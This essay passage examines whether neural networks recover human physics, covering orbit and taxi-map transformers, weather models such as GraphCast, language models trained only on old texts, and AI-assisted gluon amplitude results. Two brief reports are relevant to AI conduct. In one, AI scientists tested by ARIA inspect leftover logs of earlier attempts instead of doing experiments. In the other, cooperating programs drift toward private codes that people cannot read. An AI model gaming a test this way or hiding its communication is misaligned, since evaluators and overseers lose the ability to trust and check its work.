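What the new networks contained depended on how many past positions they could see. Liu and colleagues measured how well a weighted sum of the internal numbers could reproduce various human quantities:

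| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Size and shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network has seen at least one complete orbit and can continue the ellipse, as Kepler would. With two, it has to work out how the motion is changing. For short time steps, Newton's mechanics gives

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²,

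and since the network already has the current and previous positions, it needs only the acceleration. This is the same form of rule that Wu and Tegmark's program found for a falling ball.

The result shows that a transformer can acquire Newtonian quantities, but people again built in much of Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues chose two positions as the input because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also gave every orbit the same central mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the star's mass varied tenfold. Two positions do not reveal that mass, because a planet with the same position and velocity accelerates ten times as much around the heaviest star as around the lightest. A network would need at least three positions to infer it.

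The networks that saw more of each orbit also predicted more accurately, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to errors in individual positions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's quantities over Newton's. Both sets are human concepts, and each can be calculated from the other if the central mass is known. But Newton's law still applies when a third body disturbs the orbit, whereas the orbit is then no longer an exact ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

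### A map of Manhattan

A network can predict well without recovering the structure behind its data. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best network chose legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, it was full of streets that do not exist, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

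In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that network's internal numbers. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could tell from these numbers when the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they took a taxi one block from its destination and replaced the internal record of its position with that of another intersection, one block from the destination in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the false position. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used a randomly chosen intersection instead.

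Beckmann and colleagues also explained the impossible streets. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their records overlap, and one intersection can be mistaken for another when its signal is weak. The signal weakened when a ride was still far from its destination, a situation the training data hardly contained. Training rides began about 9 blocks from their destination, while test rides typically began 32 blocks away. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout the test, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

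Intersections that allow the same turns usually had similar records, so when the network mistook one for another, it often still produced a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues had treated a similar grouping in Othello as a sign that the network lacked the true board, but the taxi network had both this grouping and an accurate map. The Othello result is therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than it first appears, although the taxi network's map does not show that the orbit network contains a hidden law of gravity.

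The range of training data mattered even more. A network of the same size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes instead of random walks, met the same 90 per cent standard for only 17 per cent of the intersections. Apparently a network needs a full map to wander at random without leaving the streets, but not to drive efficiently to a destination. The choice of training task had a similar effect in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), which trained networks to solve a small puzzle cube. Networks that had first learned to represent the state of the cube relied on that representation more when choosing moves.

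*AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2025) claims that current AI architectures "fail to capture even elementary scientific laws". These cases weaken that claim, because the same architecture captured or missed the relevant structure depending on its inputs, how much of the past it could use and the variety of its data.

### Weather and the laws of motion

The orbit and taxi networks are small experiments on systems that people fully understand. Weather forecasting is a harder case, because networks compete with physics-based models that solve the equations of air flow. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a network into regular service alongside its physics-based model.

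Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested an earlier network, Pangu-Weather, as a theorist might test a new set of equations. They started from long-term average conditions, which never occur as weather, and added a single disturbance. Steady tropical heating produced the wind pattern that theory predicts, the Matsuno–Gill response, along with waves that spread to higher latitudes. Small local disturbances grew into realistic hurricanes.

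In another test they changed only the height of one pressure surface, in air that was at rest. The network produced winds that came into balance with the pressure within about six hours. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly along lines of equal pressure, because the push from high to low pressure almost cancels the sideways effect of the Earth's rotation. This is *geostrophic balance*, and it gives a wind speed of

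V = (g/f) × slope of the pressure surface,

where g is the acceleration of gravity and f depends on latitude. At 45 degrees, a surface that drops 100 m over 500 km corresponds to a wind of about 19 m/s.

Geostrophic balance is a limiting case of the laws of motion that becomes accurate when V/(fL) is small, where L is the distance over which the wind changes. For a 10 m/s wind that changes over 1,000 km, this ratio is about 0.1, so real winds depart slightly from the balance. These departures matter because they are linked to rising air and rain.

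*On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) compared forecasts from the neural network Pangu-Weather, from 12 hours to five days ahead, with observation-based records and the European Centre's physics-based model. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, both the balanced winds and the departures from balance were too weak, and they weakened further as the forecast went on. The winds and pressures also became increasingly inconsistent with each other, although the broad pressure pattern still looked plausible.

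The two sets of results are compatible because Hakim and Masanam examined whether the main response to a disturbance was realistic, while the later comparison examined smaller terms over several days. The network seems to have learned the limiting law better than the corrections to it. Deriving geostrophic balance from the laws of motion also gives the corrections, so this difference is a reason to doubt that the network contained the full laws.

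### Cyclones inside GraphCast

More recent work looks inside such networks. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with a list of 512 internal numbers at each of 40,962 points on the globe. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) analysed these lists with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns, or *features*, from a large stock. It learned 4,096 features, none of them specified in advance, and could use 32 for each list.

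Some features followed the seasons or the time of day. Another was active where there were tropical cyclones, in every major ocean basin. Two others tracked the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast neither takes sea ice as an input nor predicts it. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from its effect on the weather. However, they found only a correlation and did not test whether the network uses this information.

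They did test the cyclone feature, by strengthening or weakening it at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The forecast storm became stronger or weaker accordingly and kept roughly the same path. In a hurricane the winds curve so tightly that geostrophic balance no longer holds, and the balance becomes

g × slope = v²/r + fv,

where v is the wind speed and r the distance from the eye. At 30 km from the eye, increasing a 50 m/s wind by a tenth requires a pressure surface about 20 per cent steeper. For moderate changes to the feature, the network altered winds and pressures together in the way this law requires. When they strengthened the feature by half, the storm grew without limit and became unphysical.

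This is good evidence that the network uses something like the concept of a cyclone. Whether it contains the law of balance as a general rule is less clear. GraphCast trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so every storm in its training data came close to obeying the law. MacMillan and Ouellette also acknowledge that the network's later layers may have corrected the change they made, in which case the test would measure the network's ability to repair disturbances more than its concept of a cyclone.

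Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, asked whether GraphCast has a single cyclone feature. They studied 205 cyclones and trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the model. In their main autoencoder, one feature matched the cyclones' positions much better than any other, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.20 for the next best. It also followed the pattern of pressure around the storm. But information about a cyclone's strength was spread over hundreds of features. The features differed between the five autoencoders, and in the weakest case the best overlap was 0.35. In all five, though, each property involved several features, and position shared some of them with pressure.

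GraphCast's description of a cyclone therefore matches a meteorologist's only approximately, as two nearly efficient descriptions match in the theory of condensation. Some of its features also seem to help with forecasting more than they describe the present state. In the deeper layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's current position matched its position six hours later even better.

### Storms outside the record

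Extreme weather shows how a fitted pattern differs from a law. The equation for the winds around a hurricane holds for a storm of any strength, so a physics-based model can use it for storms stronger than any on record. A network that has only been fitted to past storms doesn't have that equation to rely on. In a 2025 study cited by MacMillan and Ouellette, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do.

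That failure is easiest to explain by the limited range of the training data, since the networks do well on ordinary weather. But a network that goes wrong as soon as a storm exceeds the strongest one in its training data has learned at best an approximation to the law within that range. Training on stronger storms would extend the range but would not necessarily teach the network the law. Simulations could supply those storms, but the missing physics would then come from physics-based models.

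### Finding only what people look for

In *Physics Steering*, Fear (2025) also steered Walrus, a large neural network that simulates many kinds of physical system. Comparing its activations (internal values) in contrasting simulations gave a single direction for each of vorticity (the local rotation of a fluid), diffusion and the passage of time. Adding or subtracting these directions created or removed vortices, strengthened or weakened diffusion, and made the simulation run faster or slower.

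This shows that the network uses quantities close to human ones, but the method finds only concepts for which someone has prepared a contrast. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study of orbit networks, where they had to know about force and ellipses before looking for them. If a network contained an equally useful but unfamiliar quantity, neither method would reveal it.

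Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they do not start from a list of human concepts. According to MacMillan and Ouellette, researchers have used them to find biologically meaningful concepts in networks trained on proteins. But people still have to interpret the features. In GraphCast, some features had no obvious meaning, and others were active at fixed points of the grid the network computes on, whatever the weather. An unfamiliar feature may therefore be a physical quantity that people have overlooked or a by-product of the network's design.

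## Language models that start from human physics

Researchers have to interpret GraphCast's features before they can compare them with human concepts, but they can read a language model's output directly, because it uses the words and symbols of physicists. However, the model's agreement with human physics, like its agreement with human geometry in the town example, may come from its training texts. If asked to modify Newton's law of gravitation, it would probably add a small correction and check that the correction vanishes in ordinary conditions, because published proposals usually do this. Proposals that don't match known physics in those conditions are seldom published, so the model has seen mostly ones that do.

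A theory written by a language model is therefore more likely than any other machine-made theory to contain human physics at the level of predictions, laws and concepts. To find out whether its agreement with human physics comes from the world or from its training texts, researchers would have to weaken the influence of the texts. They could reward something other than human-style explanation, or withhold part of human physics during training.

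### Rewarding accuracy instead of explanation

Shalyt and colleagues describe the history of physics as a movement from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to finding equations that fit data, such as Kepler's laws, and then to building theories on principles, such as relativity. They think the most visible contributions of AI have moved the other way, from early programs that searched for equations to recent successes, such as AlphaFold, that predict without giving equations. They attribute this to what people have chosen to reward, not to a law of AI development.

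They sort discoveries into three rough categories: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. Weather networks belong to the first category and formulas for particle collisions to the second, but there is no AI example of the third.

Rewarding a system only for accuracy does not encourage it to keep human concepts that don't make it more accurate. In some experiments, cooperating programs drifted from natural language towards private codes. Researchers have also begun to let language models reason in internal numbers instead of words. Shalyt and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that some discoveries will rest on new mathematics that machines can pass to one another but cannot explain to people.

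If such a theory fully explained the measurements it shares with human physics, the results on natural latents would still apply, and people could in principle recover temperature from it, though not necessarily force.

A recent result in mathematics suggests that people can come to understand some discoveries that are opaque at first. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. According to Shalyt and colleagues, the construction was hard to understand at first, but it was later reworked in geometrical terms and generalised. Anyone can verify a counterexample by calculation before understanding it. A physical theory is harder to check because it makes an unlimited number of predictions, and people who do not understand it cannot easily tell which ones to test.

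Shalyt and colleagues also doubt that every field has a simple theory. In many materials the electrons' behaviour does not separate into scales, so there may be no short effective theory, and accurate prediction may be the best available result. If people find no recognisable law in a protein-folding network, they may have missed it, or there may not be one.

### Models with a cutoff date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known way to withhold human physics from a model. He asked whether a model trained on nothing written after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

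Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is a small attempt of this kind. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and on following instructions, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In this last stage, the prompts describe evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the light that hot bodies emit or the way light knocks electrons out of metal, and the model has to reason about why the old physics fails.

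This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test. According to its model card, it is an earlier milestone, a later version is the best, and the model should be expected to do well only on physics prompts. The task is also much easier than Einstein's or Planck's, because someone who knows the later history chose the puzzling experiments, and explaining why a theory fails is only a first step towards replacing it. Later physics could also get in through the rewards, if the person or system grading the answers has information from after 1900.

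The Einstein Test, proposed in May 2026, sets stricter rules. Developers would first submit their system's design and training procedure. An expert committee would then choose a historical breakthrough that the developers had not been told about and assemble the knowledge available before it. The system could train on this material and request experiments, and the experts would carry out those that had been feasible at the time. The system would pass if its answer was formally equivalent to the historical discovery or superseded it.

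The organisers would have to describe the unsolved problem without hinting at the solution. This is especially hard for general relativity, because few people in 1911 thought gravity needed a new theory. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, the motion of Mercury, so a program trained to reduce its errors would have had almost none to work on. He thinks a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have arrived at the assumptions. This is a position paper, and its claim about what language models can never do goes well beyond its supporting historical case.

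"Formally equivalent" also needs a definition. A system might arrive at the rival theory mentioned earlier, which makes the same predictions as general relativity but describes gravity as a force in a twisted spacetime. Judges would pass it if they compared predictions, but might not if they compared concepts.

A model with a 1911 cutoff has read Newton and Maxwell, so it would not be surprising if its theory of gravity reduced to Newton's for weak fields. Even a complete success would show only that a model that has read the same books as physicists could make the same advance, and would leave open what a learner without those books would do.

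### How later knowledge gets in

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model of this type, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Hassabis's test would not work on it, because general relativity was fifteen years old at its training cutoff. They suggest testing whether such models can produce later inventions instead, such as Turing's 1936 account of computing machines, but they have not reported an attempt.

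Levine and colleagues found it difficult to keep out later knowledge. Old books can carry modern introductions or footnotes, and library records can give the wrong date. They built a filter for anachronisms, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into their model. They then turned it into a chat model with the help of two current models, one of which graded its answers. Willison (2026) observes in *Introducing talkie* that the chat version is therefore not purely historical.

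Questioning a model is an unreliable way to find leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the chat version called a second world war unlikely, although Levine and colleagues had found that the model contained some details of it. A model may therefore contain later knowledge that it does not show when asked but could still use to solve a problem.

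Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930 and was highest for those of the 1950s and 1960s. This rise does not by itself establish a clean cutoff, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, found a similar rise in models whose texts did not stop at the date in question, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used as the test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds that even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a modern account of that event.

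In a test of whether a model can derive relativity, a few leaked sentences about the United Nations are harmless, but a leaked footnote saying that gravity curves space would give away the central idea. A filter that looks for modern vocabulary might miss the footnote, since "gravity", "curve" and "space" are all old words.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid the problem of dates by giving current models known discoveries rewritten as puzzles, without the field's technical terms. This prevents a model from answering by matching words, but it still has the ideas and may recognise a familiar problem in unfamiliar language.

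Simulated worlds with invented laws avoid this, since no book describes those laws. But they can leak in another way. When ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested AI scientists in such worlds, some tried to inspect earlier attempts when old logs were visible, instead of working out the rules from new experiments.

### What a small model's failure shows

A small model's failure to rediscover relativity is weak evidence about what large ones can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as GPT-1900 and about thirteen times as many as Levine and colleagues' model.

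Levine and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design, one on old texts and one on the modern web, and showed each a few example programs in Python, a programming language that did not exist until decades after 1930. The models trained on old texts did far worse, and every correct program they wrote was a single simple line or a small change to an example. One was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote a decoder by changing the plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

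The pairs also suggest a control for rediscovery tests. A model of the same size trained on modern text could be given comparably hard problems whose answers it has not seen. If it fails too, the dated model's failure probably reflects its size. If it succeeds, the explanation must lie in the old texts or in the problem. The models could still differ for mundane reasons such as transcription quality. Levine and colleagues found that machine-read scans of old books gave only 30 per cent of the performance that human transcriptions gave for the same amount of computing.

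The supply of old text may also limit such tests permanently. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT, but less text survives from before 1911. If the largest possible 1911 model failed, one could still argue that a model needs more text than survives from the period to make Einstein's step, although Einstein himself had read far less. A success with no leaks would therefore be easier to interpret than any failure.

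### A formula for a case that physicists thought was zero

Language models have already contributed to new results in physics that people can check against known theory. One result concerns the scattering amplitudes of particle collisions, whose squared sizes give the probabilities of the outcomes. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, have a helicity of either plus or minus. Physicists had often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has minus helicity and more than three gluons take part.

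*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard argument that these amplitudes are zero. Each gluon contributes a polarisation vector, and to produce a single number, each vector must combine with either another polarisation or a momentum. If only one gluon has minus helicity, physicists can choose a description in which every product of two polarisations is zero. All n vectors must then combine with momenta, but the equations supply at most n − 2, so the amplitude is zero.

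The argument does not cover one special arrangement of momenta, called half-collinear, because the convenient description then involves dividing by zero. In ordinary spacetime, momenta can be half-collinear only if they are all parallel. Momenta that are not all parallel can be half-collinear in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, or when they are complex numbers.

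For one gluon that decays into several others in this arrangement, Guevara and colleagues give the essential part of the amplitude as

A₃ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃) for three gluons,

A₄ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃) · ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) for four.

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons named. Every extra gluon adds one more bracket, so the result is always +1, −1 or 0. Before this simplification, the expression for six gluons had 32 terms. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula for any number of gluons, and an unreleased OpenAI model then proved it. Two of the five physicists work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, but the group also checked the formula by hand with an established method equivalent to the usual calculation.

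One of their checks uses Weinberg's soft theorem, which states what must happen as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. For four gluons, A₄ must become ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) times A₃. The formula passes because its last bracket is exactly that factor. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is not zero in this arrangement, so a four-gluon amplitude that was zero everywhere, as had been presumed, would violate the theorem.

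But a wrong result could pass this check. If every amplitude were multiplied by seven, the soft theorem would still hold, and so would the other consistency conditions that Guevara and colleagues tested, because each only relates amplitudes to one another. The proof and the hand calculation establish that the result is correct, and the limits are useful mainly for catching mistakes early.

The new result contains the old one, since the amplitude is still zero for all other arrangements of momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives this by another route and acknowledges the exceptions. The underlying theory and its concepts have not changed. With the model's help, physicists corrected their belief about what the equations imply. A sequel, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026),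 finds the same loophole for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and reports that the two AI models played a significant part at every stage.

### Hall's exponent

A wrong theory can also have the right limit, as the fifth force did. In 1894, for example, Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. If gravity is inversely proportional to distance to the power 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury's unexplained advance of 43 arcseconds a century is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per revolution, so δ has to be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

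Hall's law passes every ordinary test of containing Newton's. Its limit as δ goes to zero is exactly Newton's law. Even at Hall's value of δ, the ratio of the Sun's pull at Mercury to its pull at Neptune differs from the Newtonian ratio by less than one part in a million.

But Hall's law gives every orbiting body the same advance per orbit, about a tenth of an arcsecond. The Moon orbits the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its closest point to the Earth should advance by nearly 140 arcseconds in that time. The Sun's pull already turns the Moon's orbit through a full circle in about nine years, so astronomers could detect the extra advance only by calculating the Sun's effect very accurately. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Brown's calculations became accurate enough to rule it out.

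Hall set the one adjustable number in his law to fit the observation of Mercury, so the fit was no evidence for the law. Einstein's theory matched the same observation without any such adjustment.

The difference matters for machines because a search program can adjust far more than one number. Shalyt and colleagues describe recent work that starts from a known low-energy theory and searches for deeper theories that reduce to it, so every theory found has the right limit by construction. Physicists learn something from a limit only if the search did not use it, just as the Moon's motion provided a test of the law Hall had fitted to Mercury.

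### When a check fails

A check that a new theory recovers an old one can itself be wrong. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered an equation very close to the final one for general relativity. As Zahavy recounts, they rejected it because it did not seem to give Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields. The equation was sound, but they had made a wrong assumption about what such fields look like, and it took Einstein two more years to return to it. Anyone who checks a machine's theory could make the same mistake, particularly if the theory uses unfamiliar mathematics that has to be translated first.

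If the calculation is right, the next question is whether anyone has made measurements where the theories disagree. A machine's theory that put an airliner's kinetic energy 1 per cent away from Newton's value would be wrong, because Newton's formula is well tested at that speed. Disagreeing with Newton about the surface of a neutron star would not count against a theory, because Newton's formula is inaccurate there. The gluon formula disagreed with a claim that physicists had extended beyond the argument for it, so the old claim had to be revised.

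Mercury was harder to judge because the measurements disagreed with a theory that had succeeded almost everywhere else. Astronomers reasonably suspected an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy suggests that a program designed to find the shortest description of the data might make the same kind of repair instead of rethinking space and time. Vulcan, Hall's exponent and relativity could all account for Mercury's orbit, so astronomers needed other observations to choose between them. They had the Moon's orbit and the results of Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition, which found that the Sun bends starlight by about the amount Einstein had predicted.

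A machine's theory might instead pass every numerical check but lack a human concept, as relativity lacks a present shared by the whole universe. That is no reason to reject it, though people would want to know why the old concept had worked so well. Where its predictions differ from the old theory's, physicists can calculate the conditions in which the difference would exceed their instruments' error, and test both theories there. They cannot test the gluon formula this way, because no laboratory can produce momenta in a spacetime with two time dimensions, so confidence in it depends on the proof.
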